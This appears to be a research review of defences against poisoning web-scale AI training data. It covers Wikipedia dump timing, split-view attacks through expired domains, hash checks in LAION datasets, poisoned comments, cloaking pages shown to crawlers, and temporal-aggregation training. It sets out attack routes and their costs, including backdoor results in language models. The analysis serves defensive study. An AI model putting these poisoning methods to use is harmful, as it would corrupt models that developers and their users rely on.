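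Software developers have more practical experience with waiting periods. An attacker who steals a maintainer's credentials can publish a malicious version of a popular software package, which automated tools may install within minutes. A "dependency cooldown" tells these tools to ignore versions below a certain age. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* explains that its update tool, Dependabot, now waits three days by default. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 attacks involving 41 malicious versions, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of those versions and a seven-day cooldown 40. Among 4,229 malicious versions on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, 76% had a public warning within a day, 83% within a week and 90% within 30 days. Like Wikipedia's reversion times, these figures cover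 only attacks that somebody discovered. However, software attacks and false Wikipedia edits are discovered in different ways. When attackers compromised the Python package LiteLLM, the registry that hosted it, PyPI, received 13 reports from users and blocked the malicious versions after 2 hours and 32 minutes (PyPI, 2026). By then, users had downloaded them more than 119,000 times. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait rely on others to install the package first, and insanitybit (2025), in *On dependency cooldowns*, argues that past attacks cannot show what would happen if everyone waited. A holding period for Wikipedia avoids this difficulty because the live page stays public while the curator waits. But malicious software can be detected from what it does when it runs, such as sending stolen passwords to an unfamiliar server, whereas a false sentence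 is discovered only if someone reads it and recognises that it is wrong.

Holding content back makes the dataset less up to date. With a one-day holding period, it lacks the last day's contributions from untrusted editors, though it includes corrections by trusted moderators. Wikimedia's old schedule left up to 19 days between English dumps, so one more day would have made little difference to most users. A month would matter more, especially for articles about elections, disasters or recent deaths. These articles also attract many editors, so the delay is probably less necessary for them than for rarely edited pages. A curator could therefore use a short holding period for busy articles and a long one for the rest, which would keep most of the recent news and give slow moderators more time.

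A holding period would lose less information than leaving out all recent content, which some training methods do to obtain a formal guarantee. The curator can keep whatever moderators have not rejected, but has no guarantee about the edits they missed.

Developers who train on an old dump could get the benefit of a long holding period without further delay. If a dump is six months old, moderators have had six months to repair the live pages, and Wikipedia's public edit histories record their changes. Before training, the developer could match the dump to these histories and replace any revisions that trusted moderators have since reverted, though the matching would take extra work.

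## Which defences dataset maintainers have adopted

Hashes are the only defence with documented adoption in response to these attacks. Carlini and colleagues wrote to the maintainers of all ten datasets in their original study and suggested that each publish SHA-256 hashes of its images. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, and six of the other eight datasets added them.

| Dataset | Released | Hashes of the images |
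|---|---|---|
| PubFig, FaceScrub | 2010, 2014 | Published before the disclosure |
| VGG Face | 2015 | None |
| Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M | 2018, 2021 | Added after the disclosure |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | Added after the disclosure |
| LAION-5B (three parts, counted as three datasets) | 2022 | Added after the disclosure |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | Perceptual hash only |
| MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb, OBELISC | 2023 | None |
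| Re-LAION-5B | 2024 | Carried over from LAION-5B |
| LAION-BVD | 2026 | None in the list of released material |

Six out of eight is a high rate, but the six datasets come from only two organisations. Google released the two Conceptual datasets and employed five of the paper's nine authors. LAION, a non-profit research group, maintains the other four. The three datasets from 2023 appeared after the first version of the paper and still had no hashes.

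Carlini and colleagues also published their own backup of the hashes for the datasets where they had the original images or something close to them.

### What LAION's hashes cover

LAION computed hashes for LAION-5B in March 2023, about a month after Carlini and colleagues' paper first appeared, and cites the paper as its reason (LAION, 2024). Carlini and colleagues describe the published hashes as SHA-256, but LAION mentions MD5 and SHA-1, which are older and weaker.

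Using MD5, the weaker function, probably makes little difference against the cheapest attack, which is buying an expired domain. The buyer would need a file that matches the hash of an existing image, and nobody has a practical way to construct one. Researchers can, however, construct two files with the same MD5 hash, so MD5 would fail against someone who prepared a matching pair in advance, put the harmless image online before LAION computed its hashes, and swapped it for the other one later.

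The date of the hashes is a more serious limitation. LAION-5B draws on Common Crawl archives up to September 2022, and according to LAION's *FAQ*, the group discarded the images after comparing them with their captions. The hashes therefore probably come from a second download, made at least several months after the crawls. If someone had replaced an image in the meantime, LAION would have hashed the replacement.

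LAION-400M has the same problem, since nobody kept its original files. Carlini and colleagues looked for attacks by comparing CLIP's numerical descriptions of the original images with its descriptions of the images they downloaded in April 2022. By then, 175 million of the dataset's 408 million images had changed, though the test counted even slight differences. They then searched for domains that had changed owners and served altered images, and found none. They report no such search for LAION-5B. In Conceptual Captions 3M they found one such domain, but its new owner was a squatter who answered every image request with an advertisement.

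After withdrawing LAION-5B in December 2023 over links to child sexual abuse material, LAION also used its hashes to find those links. It compared the hashes with lists of more than 16 million from child-protection organisations and the researcher who had reported the problem, and removed 2,236 matching links without anyone having to open them. This gives maintainers a reason to publish hashes even if they doubt that anyone will poison their dataset.

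Re-LAION-5B, the cleaned version of LAION-5B, lists 5.5 billion images. According to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*, it supplies each image's address and a hash of the image file. LAION writes that hash comparison "allows only matches to previously checked samples to become part of the datasets", but this is true only for users who make the comparison.

### A check that users have to turn on

LAION suggests downloading the images with img2dataset, to which Carlini and colleagues added a hash check. The check is off by default, according to the documentation for version 1.47.0 on PyPI. The program computes a SHA-256 hash of each file and stores it with the image's other details, but does not compare it with anything. To turn on the check, the user has to specify which column of the dataset's list contains the published hashes and what type they are.

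For LAION-5B, the user also has to switch the program from SHA-256 to MD5. The documentation offers this to anyone who wants "to be extra safe", and warns that some of the rejected images are still good and have only changed slightly.

A user who forgets this step may be unable to do it later. By default, the program shrinks each picture to 256 by 256 pixels and saves only the smaller version, so the user no longer has the original file needed to compute an MD5 hash. The stored SHA-256 hash can't be compared with a published MD5 hash. The user would have to download the images again, by which time more of them would have changed.

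By default, img2dataset uses a different protection, skipping any image whose website sends a header asking AI developers not to use it. It could also check hashes by default whenever a list includes them. The likely objection is the loss of data, since a strict check would have removed 62% of the images still available from Conceptual Captions 3M.

Nobody knows how many users turn on the check. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues logged requests to domains they had bought, but such logs would not show who uses the check, because the program compares the hashes after the server has sent the image. New users may not learn that the check exists. In May 2026, LAION's Hugging Face page for the English part of the more strictly filtered Re-LAION-5B showed 1,781 downloads in the past month but had no dataset card, where maintainers usually put instructions.

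LAION's newest large collection, the video dataset LAION-BVD, appears to have weaker defences than Re-LAION-5B. LAION lists the released material as 1.3 billion video addresses, captions, metadata, training code and evaluation details, but does not mention hashes. The *Dataset Versions* page includes several versions with only addresses and metadata, so people who choose those have to download the videos themselves.

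Expired domains are a much smaller danger for this dataset, because its videos are on YouTube (97.1%), Vimeo and Dailymotion. An attacker would need to control the uploader's account instead of buying a lapsed domain, and YouTube lets uploaders trim or blur an existing video but not replace it with a new one at the same address. File hashes would also work badly, because video platforms convert each upload into several formats and may convert it again later. Two downloads of the same video can therefore differ even if nobody has tampered with it.

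### How Wikimedia publishes Wikipedia now

Carlini and colleagues sent Wikimedia their analysis of the attack and their proposed defences, but their paper does not report any change to the dumps.

In August 2026, Wikimedia's downloads page directed users to its new export system, MediaWiki Content File Exports, instead of the old XML dumps. Both provide the editable source text of every page on every public Wikimedia site.

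The old dumps have also become less frequent. An earlier version of Wikimedia's page listed them as "usually twice a month", while the 2026 page lists them as monthly. This roughly halves the number of dumps an attacker can target in a year. But a poisoned dump would remain the latest one for a month, compared with at most 19 days under the 2022 schedule, so more people might download it.

Wikimedia's 2026 downloads page does not specify the order in which the new software copies articles, whether all articles share one cut-off time, or whether there is a delay for review. No public sign was found that Wikimedia has adopted either proposed timing defence. This is weak evidence that it hasn't, since a downloads page might not cover such details.

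The missing information determines how predictable the new exports are. If the software still copies articles in order of their IDs, the 2022 method should work again once an attacker has compared an export or two with the edit histories. If all articles share a published cut-off time, the attacker does not need to predict anything and could edit five minutes before the cut-off instead of an hour before an estimated copying time. Based on English Wikipedia's reversion curve, half of the edits would be included instead of about a third.

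A shared cut-off would also help the defenders. To exploit the exact timing, an attacker would have to make all the edits within the same few minutes, when Wikipedia's limits on fast editing would be most likely to stop them. If Wikimedia generates the files some time after the cut-off, moderators will already have reverted many of the bad edits, and the software could skip those revisions. This would have the same effect as a holding period, with no extra delay.

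Developers can also get articles from Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service. Its Snapshot API supplies regularly updated copies of articles as web pages, and its On-demand API supplies individual articles. Both are available with a free account. A developer who picks a snapshot on a day of their choosing is harder to target because the attacker does not know which snapshot to poison. However, each snapshot could still include any vandalism present when Wikimedia copied the page.

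Wikimedia used to publish some of these copies as free files, and in early 2025 it provided an MD5 hash with each one. The hash lets a user detect a damaged download but does not protect against frontrunning. The files also included the date each article last changed, which is more useful. A developer could identify articles edited in the final day before the dump and use an earlier revision of each.

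Wikimedia's *Analytics Datasets* page describes another resource that could help, a record of edits, users and pages since 2001. It marks which revisions reverted others and which ones they reverted, so a developer could repair an old dump before training without working this out from the raw edit histories. It also counts each user's edits, which could roughly indicate whose reversions to trust. Wikimedia added these fields to make analysis easier and does not present them as a defence, so the developer would have to build a check that uses them.

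### Official guidance

The most detailed official advice on the two attacks is in *AI Data Security*, a guide from the US National Security Agency, the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guide (*New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025), but following its advice is voluntary.

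To defend against split-view poisoning, the agencies recommend that curators "attach a cryptographic hash to all raw data referenced in the dataset" and that users check the hashes at download. The agencies do not mention how much of a dataset this check can remove.

They also want curators to certify, as far as they can, that a dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material when they publish it. This certificate would not cover the period after publication, when most split-view attacks would take place, and a curator could not easily give one for billions of images.

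A developer may store a downloaded dataset for months before training, and someone with access could alter it during that time. Carlini and colleagues do not address this risk, but the agencies advise keeping the data in a cryptographically signed database and verifying the database's certificate at the start of every training run. If the check fails, the developer should stop the training and look for changes.

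To defend against frontrunning, the agencies suggest that dataset collectors such as Wikipedia copy pages in a random order, or freeze the content and publish the dump only after reviewers have had time to check recent edits.

Both leave out important parts of what Carlini and colleagues proposed. The researchers wanted Wikipedia to shuffle the articles and also copy them more slowly, but the agencies present these as alternatives. Shuffling alone would do little for a small language edition that takes an hour to copy. Taken literally, the advice to freeze edits would lock the live page, so moderators could not repair it during the review. The researchers proposed freezing only the copy and then applying trusted moderators' reversions to it.

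The agencies advise people who use Wikipedia dumps to check the data for manipulation and to "only use snapshots verified by a trusted party". They do not name any organisation that verifies dumps.

For pages from the open web, "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" recommends trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. It advises organisations that lack the resources to vet such data not to use it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists. Few developers are likely to follow that advice, because most language models depend on this kind of data.

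The guidance does not independently confirm that the attacks or the defences work. The agencies attribute the findings to "2023 investigations by various industry professionals", but the only source they cite for them is the paper by Carlini and colleagues. They also misstate one of its results, writing that attackers could poison "as much as 6.5%" of Wikipedia. The researchers calculated 6.5% as a lower bound, though they doubted that anyone could reach it in practice.

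The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2025 report on attacks against machine learning, NIST AI 100-2, is more general. NIST (2025) describes it as a classification of attacks and a shared vocabulary, intended to inform other standards and practice guides. *AI Data Security* cites the previous edition for its general account of such attacks.

*AI Data Security* recommends adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples, but this advice already looks doubtful. The agencies limit it to cases with few poisoned examples and cite the AI Exchange, an online guide from the software security group OWASP. In a study published later the same year, Souly and colleagues found that extra clean text did not stop a simple backdoor. Against attacks of that kind, a curator would do better to let fewer malicious edits into the dataset than to dilute them.

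## Comparing page versions over time on the open web

Both timing defences for Wikipedia depend on moderators who find and revert bad edits. Most training text for language models comes from general crawls of the web, which nobody moderates as a whole.

Carlini and colleagues give three reasons why poisoning is harder to prevent in a crawl such as Common Crawl. The crawl has no trusted first version of each page to compare later copies with, and no trusted curator who can recognise a malicious edit. Web pages also have no normal amount of change between versions, so a large change is not suspicious in itself. They conclude that any decision about which domains to trust is "ad-hoc at best".

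Many site owners remove spam from their pages, but a crawl does not record why a comment disappeared, so a developer cannot tell whether the owner judged it malicious or redesigned the page. If the attacker owns the site, for instance after buying an expired domain, nobody else can correct it.

Common Crawl revisits many of the same pages and keeps the copies from each crawl, so a developer can compare them and look for suspicious changes.

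### When Common Crawl visits a page

Common Crawl runs about one crawl a month. The August 2026 crawl ran from 7 to 20 August and saved 2.14 billion pages (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). The starting date varies by about a week. The June crawl began on 2 June (Common Crawl, *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026) and the April crawl on 10 April (Common Crawl, *April 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). The July crawl took longer than the other three, from 7 to 25 July (Common Crawl, *July 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). Common Crawl released the data from all four crawls three to five days after crawling ended.

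An attacker can therefore predict roughly which two or three weeks a crawl will cover, but has much less information about whether and when the crawler will visit a particular page. Common Crawl (2026) explains that its crawler estimates how fast each page changes and visits slow-changing pages less and less often, which leaves more capacity for new and busy pages. The crawler also collects only a sample of the pages on large sites. In *Incomplete crawl of a specific website?*, a thread on Common Crawl's mailing list, an engineer says that the project has to limit the number of pages per domain. The December 2019 crawl contained 128,000 addresses from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory website, about a tenth of the number that Google and Bing listed.

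Common Crawl publishes the time of each visit to the second, so an attacker can look up when the crawler reached a page in earlier months. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues had to infer visit times from edit histories. They tested predictions of the next visit only for Wikipedia, and Common Crawl's changing revisit schedule probably makes its visits harder to predict.

Exact timing matters less on the open web, however. A Wikipedia vandal's edit must be crawled before moderators revert it, but a comment on a neglected blog may stay up for years, and a domain owner can leave a page in place indefinitely. An attacker who uses a blog comment or their own domain does not need to know the day of the crawl, so randomising the order of visits would not hinder them.

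The crawl schedule also limits which pages can be compared over time. The August crawl included 0.7 billion addresses that no earlier crawl had visited, the July crawl 603 million and the June crawl 479 million. About 23% to 33% of the pages in each of these crawls therefore had no earlier copy under the same address.

Other pages have few copies. A writer for Search Engine Journal found that one of their articles appeared in only 1 of the last 12 crawls. The crawler had reached it through a newsletter link and saved it under an address that included tracking code. Software that matched pages by exact address would not connect this copy with one saved under the normal address.

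The revisit policy makes this worse for the pages where a comparison would be most informative. New text is more noteworthy on a page that has not changed for five years than on a news site's front page, but the crawler visits the old page far less often and may not copy it again until many months after the change.

### How many poisoned comments reach a dataset

Comment sections let strangers add text to websites they do not own, and Graf and colleagues studied them as a route into training data. Their attacker does not know which pages a crawler will visit and has no access to the developer's systems, but can run the filters that some developers publish. To estimate the inclusion probability, they use a method called HalfLife, which multiplies three probabilities:

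**P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)**

Each probability applies only to the pages that passed the previous stage.

| Stage | How Graf and colleagues measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Page accepts comments | Looked for comment systems on 181,857 pages from the December 2025 crawl | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | Replaced existing comments in saved pages with test comments, then extracted the plain text | 71.9% |
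| Page survives filtering | Applied the filters used for Dolma 3 | 5.5% |
| All three | Multiplied the results | 0.13% |

Filtering removes the most pages once a comment is in place. Rules on features such as length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, the language filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of what remained. A check for duplicate documents made no difference.

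These filters score whole pages, so whether a comment survives depends mainly on the page around it. Pages with their original comments survived filtering 7.2% of the time, which Graf and colleagues did not find significantly different from 5.5%. They also had a language model repeatedly reword malicious comments using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival.

At 0.13%, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents has to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those pages have no comments, so the attacker would post only around 6,300 comments. These would be spread over thousands of websites, making them much harder to notice than the same number of edits to Wikipedia, where a single community watches every article.

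The estimate does not account for time. Graf and colleagues replaced archived comments with their test comments, and the archived comments had evidently stayed up until the crawler arrived. A new comment would have to get past any spam filter and stay on the page until the crawler's next visit, if there was one. Each of these conditions would lower the 0.13% estimate.

Graf and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that a site may have protections that do not show in a saved page. They posted comments only on private test sites, because posting on real ones could have harmed users. They also note that they tested only one set of filters and that large AI companies may crawl and filter the web differently.

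The 3.4% may be too high. Graf and colleagues separately counted 372,883 pages with comment systems and found that 84,429 of them (23%) let people post without an account. The 3.4% may include pages that require one. If it does, and the same proportion applies, an attacker who avoided creating accounts would have to try about 820,000 pages.

The figure of 250 documents may not apply to comments. It comes from Souly and colleagues, whose poisoned documents averaged about 1,700 tokens and were largely gibberish. The test comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 3% as much text. Gibberish is also unlikely to survive if developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues did this, the gibberish attack survived in 1.2% of documents, while a claim that one company was better than another survived in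 65.3%. Ordinary claims are therefore the more realistic kind of poisoned comment, but nobody has shown that 250 of them are enough.

### What the comments did to models

To test whether such claims affect a model, Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They used three pairs of rival companies: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers favouring one company, mixed 40 of them into the training data and kept 20 for testing. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's company than to the same answer with the names swapped.

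Clean models favoured that company 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows the increase in percentage points over a clean model of the same size, before and after instruction tuning (later training that teaches a model to behave as an assistant). The column headings give the share of training tokens that came from poisoned examples.

| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% | Before tuning, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% | After tuning, 0.1% |
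|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, the poison clearly affected models of every size, and at the lowest dose it affected larger models more. Clean instruction tuning removed most of the effect. At the highest dose, about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. With only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, the remaining two or three points could be largely noise.

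The examples in the table were formatted as conversations between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily find. Examples without labels, the hardest format for a filter to spot, worked almost as well before tuning, raising the largest model's preference by 18.2 points. After tuning, they had no measurable effect on that model, whose preference was 0.3 points below the clean model's.

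These doses are high for an attack through comments. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even 0.001% is about 520,000 tokens, or 10,000 comments of the length used in the HalfLife test. At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try nearly 8 million pages. A smaller dose might still work, and an attacker could target a language with less text on the web, where Graf and colleagues suggest that poison could more easily reach a large share of the data. But their results are much better evidence that comments can enter a dataset than that comments can change a finished assistant.

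### Flagging text that is new since the last crawl

Graf and colleagues suggest three ways for developers to reduce the risk. Developers could separate comments from the article during text extraction, then either remove them or filter them more strictly. They could give less weight to pages with open comment forms. They could also run a temporal consistency check, which compares copies of the same page from different crawls and flags the page as higher risk if new user-submitted text has appeared.

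The temporal check is only a proposal. Graf and colleagues did not evaluate it, so there are no figures for how many poisoned pages it would catch or how many harmless ones it would flag. In practice, it would probably work as follows:

1. Find the most recent earlier copy of the page.
2. Extract the text of both copies with the same software, because different software would produce differences of its own.
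3. Pick out the passages that appear only in the newer copy, and decide which of them visitors wrote.
4. Remove those passages, filter them more strictly, or hold them back until a later crawl.

Common Crawl already stores a fingerprint of each copy of a page, so software can easily skip pages that have not changed at all. The fingerprint covers the whole file, though, so a new date in the footer changes it just as a new paragraph would. Common Crawl also lets web browsers fetch its data directly and suggests using this to build tools that compare versions.

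The third step weakens the case for the temporal check, because if software can reliably separate comments from the article, a developer could remove all the comments without an earlier copy. The check is worth doing only if older comments are useful enough to keep. A comment that has lasted through several crawls has probably been seen by a moderator if the site is well run, but on an abandoned blog its age is no evidence that anyone has reviewed it.

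Holding new comments back until a later crawl would be the nearest equivalent to Wikipedia's holding period. If a comment appeared in June and was gone by July, the developer could leave it out of the June data. This would use site owners' judgement without asking them for anything. But it would also remove comments that disappeared for innocent reasons, and a page the crawler rarely visits might have no later copy for a year.

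An attacker could also post a comment before the crawler's first visit. The comment would then be in the oldest copy, so no comparison would show it as new. A later comment shows up as new only once, because the software then compares the next copy against a version that already contains it. Unless the developer keeps a record of flagged passages, the attacker only has to wait for another crawl.

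Flagging every page with new comments would produce many false alarms, because nearly every crawl of an active site would find new comments, almost all of them harmless. It would also penalize pages for having active discussions.

### The search for past attacks

The best evidence on false alarms comes from Carlini and colleagues' search for past split-view attacks. They looked for domains that had both altered images and a new owner, using public registration records to find when each domain was last purchased.

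For LAION-400M, they counted an image as changed if CLIP's new description of it was less than 99% similar to the original one.

| | April 2022 | August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed images, of 408 million | 175 million (43%) | 183 million (45%) |
| Domains with at least one changed image, of 5.6 million | 4.1 million (73%) | 4.2 million (75%) |

The dataset was less than a year old at the time. Carlini and colleagues examined a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changed images. Many still belonged to their original owners or were for sale, and none appeared malicious.

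A rule that rejected every changed image would have discarded more than two-fifths of the dataset and stopped no known attack. If an attacker had replaced 1,000 images, the number used for each target in the simulated attack on this dataset, they would have made up about 1 in 175,000 of the changed images, too few to find by checking the changed images one at a time.

Checking for a new owner as well as altered images leaves few enough domains to check by hand. In Conceptual Captions 3M, only three of the domains with more than ten images seemed to have both. One belonged to the squatter who answered every request with an advertisement. The other two had the same owners as before, but their domain records had lapsed for a time and the sites had re-encoded their images.

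The two signals work well together because harmless changes rarely produce both. Websites often recompress images, and domains change hands for many reasons, but a new owner has little reason to keep serving images at the previous owner's URLs. An attacker who buys a domain to poison a dataset has to serve images at those URLs.

The result for LAION-400M is still only weak evidence that nobody attacked the dataset. The sample of a few thousand domains covered roughly 0.1% of those with changed images, and choosing the domains with the most changes favoured large hosts. An attacker who wanted a few images with particular captions might have bought a small domain outside the sample. Registration records also have gaps, since many owners hide their details and a domain can be sold privately without expiring.

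A developer could apply the same idea to text by flagging a page only if its text had changed substantially and its domain had been registered again since the previous copy. Common Crawl's records do not appear to include registration dates, so the developer would have to collect them separately. The records do include the server's IP address, but a change of address is a weaker signal because sites often move to a new hosting company.

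A change of ownership can't help detect poisoned comments, however, because they appear on sites whose owners have not changed. For comments, the temporal check that Graf and colleagues propose would need a different second signal, such as repetition. If similar passages appear on hundreds of unrelated sites between one crawl and the next, a campaign is more likely than a coincidence. An attacker could respond by varying the wording, which is easy with a language model.

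### Agreement between independent sites

A developer can also compare pages across sites rather than over time. If developers trusted only image-caption pairs that appear on many websites, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, an attacker would have to control enough sites to outnumber the rest. Carlini and colleagues compare this to reaching agreement in a blockchain. They leave the details to future research because the right method depends on how a developer processes the data and resolves conflicts.

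This approach needs no earlier copy, so it could cover new addresses, which a comparison over time cannot. But it suits content that many sites repeat, such as photographs of the Eiffel Tower with similar captions, better than forum answers and local news reports, most of which appear only once. Requiring agreement would therefore remove much of the variety that makes the web useful for training. For text, the software would also have to recognise when differently worded passages make the same claim.

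An attacker can also manufacture agreement between sites. The campaign that Graf and colleagues describe would put one claim on thousands of sites with different owners, which would look like strong support in a simple count. Repetition therefore counts for a claim under one rule and against it under the other, and a developer would have to judge whether the sites published the claim independently. Dates might help, since a claim that spread over ten years is less likely to come from a single campaign than one that appeared everywhere in the same month.

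### Content that stays because its publisher wants it there

Comparing versions of a page over time is meant to detect content that someone changed without the publisher's approval, or that a new owner substituted for the original. It does not help when the publisher is the source of the poisoned content.

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that publish pro-Kremlin propaganda in many languages. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found only 37 articles from the network in all of Common Crawl in November 2024. A year later, Common Crawl held about 40,000 from the English-language site alone. That site publishes a list of its pages for crawlers to follow, and the list was growing much faster than the number of its pages in the archive.

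Nothing in these pages' histories would trigger a temporal check. Each article is new when the crawler finds it, nobody needs to alter it afterwards, no moderator removes it, and the domain keeps the same owner. The site's overall growth is more revealing, because a jump from a few dozen pages to tens of thousands in one year is unusual. But new, honest news sites can also grow quickly, so a person would still have to look at what the site publishes. Once a developer has identified such a network, they can easily block its domains without comparing versions.

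The audit does not establish how much of this material reaches finished models. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose training data ends in December 2023, before the network had produced most of its articles. Tests with other propaganda gave mixed results. The model completed an article by the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word, and Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023. But DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, another propaganda site, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Copies in Common Crawl therefore do not reliably indicate what a model has learned. DFRLab's statement that the Pravda articles will "almost certainly" skew future models is stronger than its tests support.

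Some site owners openly want to damage AI models. In January 2026, a project called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to hide links in their pages that lead AI crawlers to poisoned data. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the data consists of computer code with logical errors and other bugs. Landymore adds that it is unclear how many owners will take part and whether AI companies can easily filter the material out.

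If a site's owner takes part in the attack, a domain with a long, honest history starts leading crawlers to poisoned pages. A check on ownership would find nothing, and the poisoned pages may be at new addresses, with no earlier copies to compare. A comparison might show a new link on the original page, but pages gain links constantly. Filters that test whether code works seem a better defence against this kind of poison than anything based on dates.

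### Pages that look different to a crawler

All these comparisons assume that the saved copy contains what a reader would see, but often it does not, for innocent technical reasons. DFRLab also examined Glassbridge, a network of websites run by Chinese public relations firms. Many of its pages load their text with JavaScript, small programs that run in the reader's browser. Common Crawl's crawler does not run these programs, so the saved copies DFRLab checked contained no article text. Advertisements disappear in the same way. Graf and colleagues found more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's saved pages, and none contained a text advertisement.

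In those cases the difference keeps propaganda and advertising out of the data. An attacker can reverse this by showing readers a normal page and sending the crawler a poisoned one. Readers then see nothing wrong, and the owner of a hacked site may never notice. If the attacker sends the crawler the same poisoned text each month, the saved copies match, so comparing them shows no change.

Documents can also show people one text and give software another, without any special server. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, found 25 ways to make a PDF whose extracted text differs from the text on the page. They tested seven commercial AI services that accept PDF uploads, and at least 12 of the methods worked on each. Their study concerns files that users give to a chatbot, but developers who extract training text from PDFs use the same kind of software. Some of the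 methods need no hidden text, so a filter that looks for invisible passages would miss them.

Detecting this requires two views of the same page at the same time. A developer could fetch a sample of pages again through an ordinary browser, from an address not linked to the crawler, and compare the visible text with the saved copy. Liu and Ming propose a similar comparison for PDFs as a longer-term defence. Running a full browser takes far more computing power than saving a file, so a developer with billions of pages could only spot-check them, perhaps focusing on domains that had recently changed hands.

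## Training methods that use the dates of the data

Hash checks, random copying orders, holding periods and comparisons between crawls are meant to keep poisoned content out of a dataset. Some will get in anyway, so a developer may also want a training method that limits its effect on the finished model. Methods with a mathematical guarantee usually ensure that the model's answer cannot change if the attacker has planted no more than a set number of examples, such as 100. A limit of this kind suits web data poorly, because someone who can plant 100 comments can often plant 10,000 for little more money.

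Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, limit when the attacker acts instead. Each training example has a birth date, the time at which it first became available for collection. Suppose that data collection ends with period E and that the poisoned examples have birth dates from period s to period e. Two numbers then describe the attack:

**earliness = E − s + 1**

**duration = e − s + 1**

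If a developer collects data monthly until the end of December, and an attacker plants examples in October and November, the attack has an earliness of three months and a duration of two. Neither number depends on how many examples the attacker planted, so a guarantee in these terms holds for any number of examples. Both are measured in whole collection periods, here months, so an attack that runs from 31 October to 1 November has a duration of two months.

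The approach assumes that attackers can control the birth date of their data only by choosing when to publish it, so they cannot publish something today and have the developer record it as three years old.

### Voting among models from different periods

Wang and Feizi's defence, temporal aggregation, works in two steps:

1. For each period, the developer trains a separate model on the data from that period and the n − 1 periods before it.
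2. To classify something new, the latest k models each vote for a label, and the label with the most votes wins.

An attack of earliness τ can change at most τ votes. All its examples date from the last τ periods, so they cannot affect a model whose training data ends before then. This limit holds for any n, because no model trains on data from after its own period.

An attack of duration τ can change up to τ + n − 1 votes. The models for the τ periods of the attack are all trained on some poisoned data, and so are the models for the next n − 1 periods, because their training data still includes data from the attack.

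If nine monthly models each train on a single month of data (n = 1, k = 9) and an attack has earliness 2, only the two newest models can have trained on poisoned data. Suppose the seven older models classify a news headline, with five voting for "politics" and two for "business". Even if the attacker makes both new models vote for "business", "politics" wins by 5 to 4. The developer does not need to know whether such an attack took place, because it could not change the result. If the older models had split 4 to 3, the two newest could decide the outcome, and the prediction would have no guarantee.

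An attack of duration 2 could fall in any two neighbouring months, so all nine votes matter. Suppose that without an attack the two newest models would have split their votes, for a total of 6 to 3 in favour of "politics". An attacker who switched the votes of two neighbouring "politics" models would change the result to 5 to 4 against it. So the same prediction can be safe against a late attack but not against an equally short attack at an unknown date.

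The method can also withstand attacks only up to a certain length, because even when all the clean models agree, they have to outnumber the poisoned ones.

| Models voting (k) | Periods per model (n) | Longest earliness covered | Longest duration covered | Periods of data processed in training (k × n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 9 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 27 |
| 25 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 25 |
| 25 | 6 | 12 | 7 | 150 |
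| 25 | 12 | 12 | 1 | 300 |

Protection against a full year of poisoning thus takes at least 25 monthly models. Giving each model more data should make it more accurate, but it weakens the protection against attacks of limited duration and multiplies the training work. Updating takes fairly little training, since each new month requires only one new model and the old ones stay as they are.

An earlier defence, Deep Partition Aggregation (2020), divides the training data into parts without regard to dates, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. One poisoned example can corrupt at most one model, but with nine models, five examples in different parts could be enough to change the result. If the developer instead divides the same data by month, a million poisoned examples from one month still corrupt only one model when n = 1.

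Wang and Feizi built a benchmark that imitates a developer who collects data continuously and deploys an updated model at regular intervals. It consists of 191,939 headlines published over 71 months by the news site HuffPost, and the task is to assign each to one of 41 categories. Testing starts in month 36, so the models always have about three years of earlier headlines to draw on. Wang and Feizi used the benchmark to check empirically that temporal aggregation works.

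This task suits the method well because news headlines are dated, the categories are fixed and small classifiers take little compute to train. However, dividing the data leaves few examples in each part. An average month contains about 2,700 headlines, or 66 per category, and rare categories have fewer. This is the main reason for choosing a larger n despite its effect on the guarantee.

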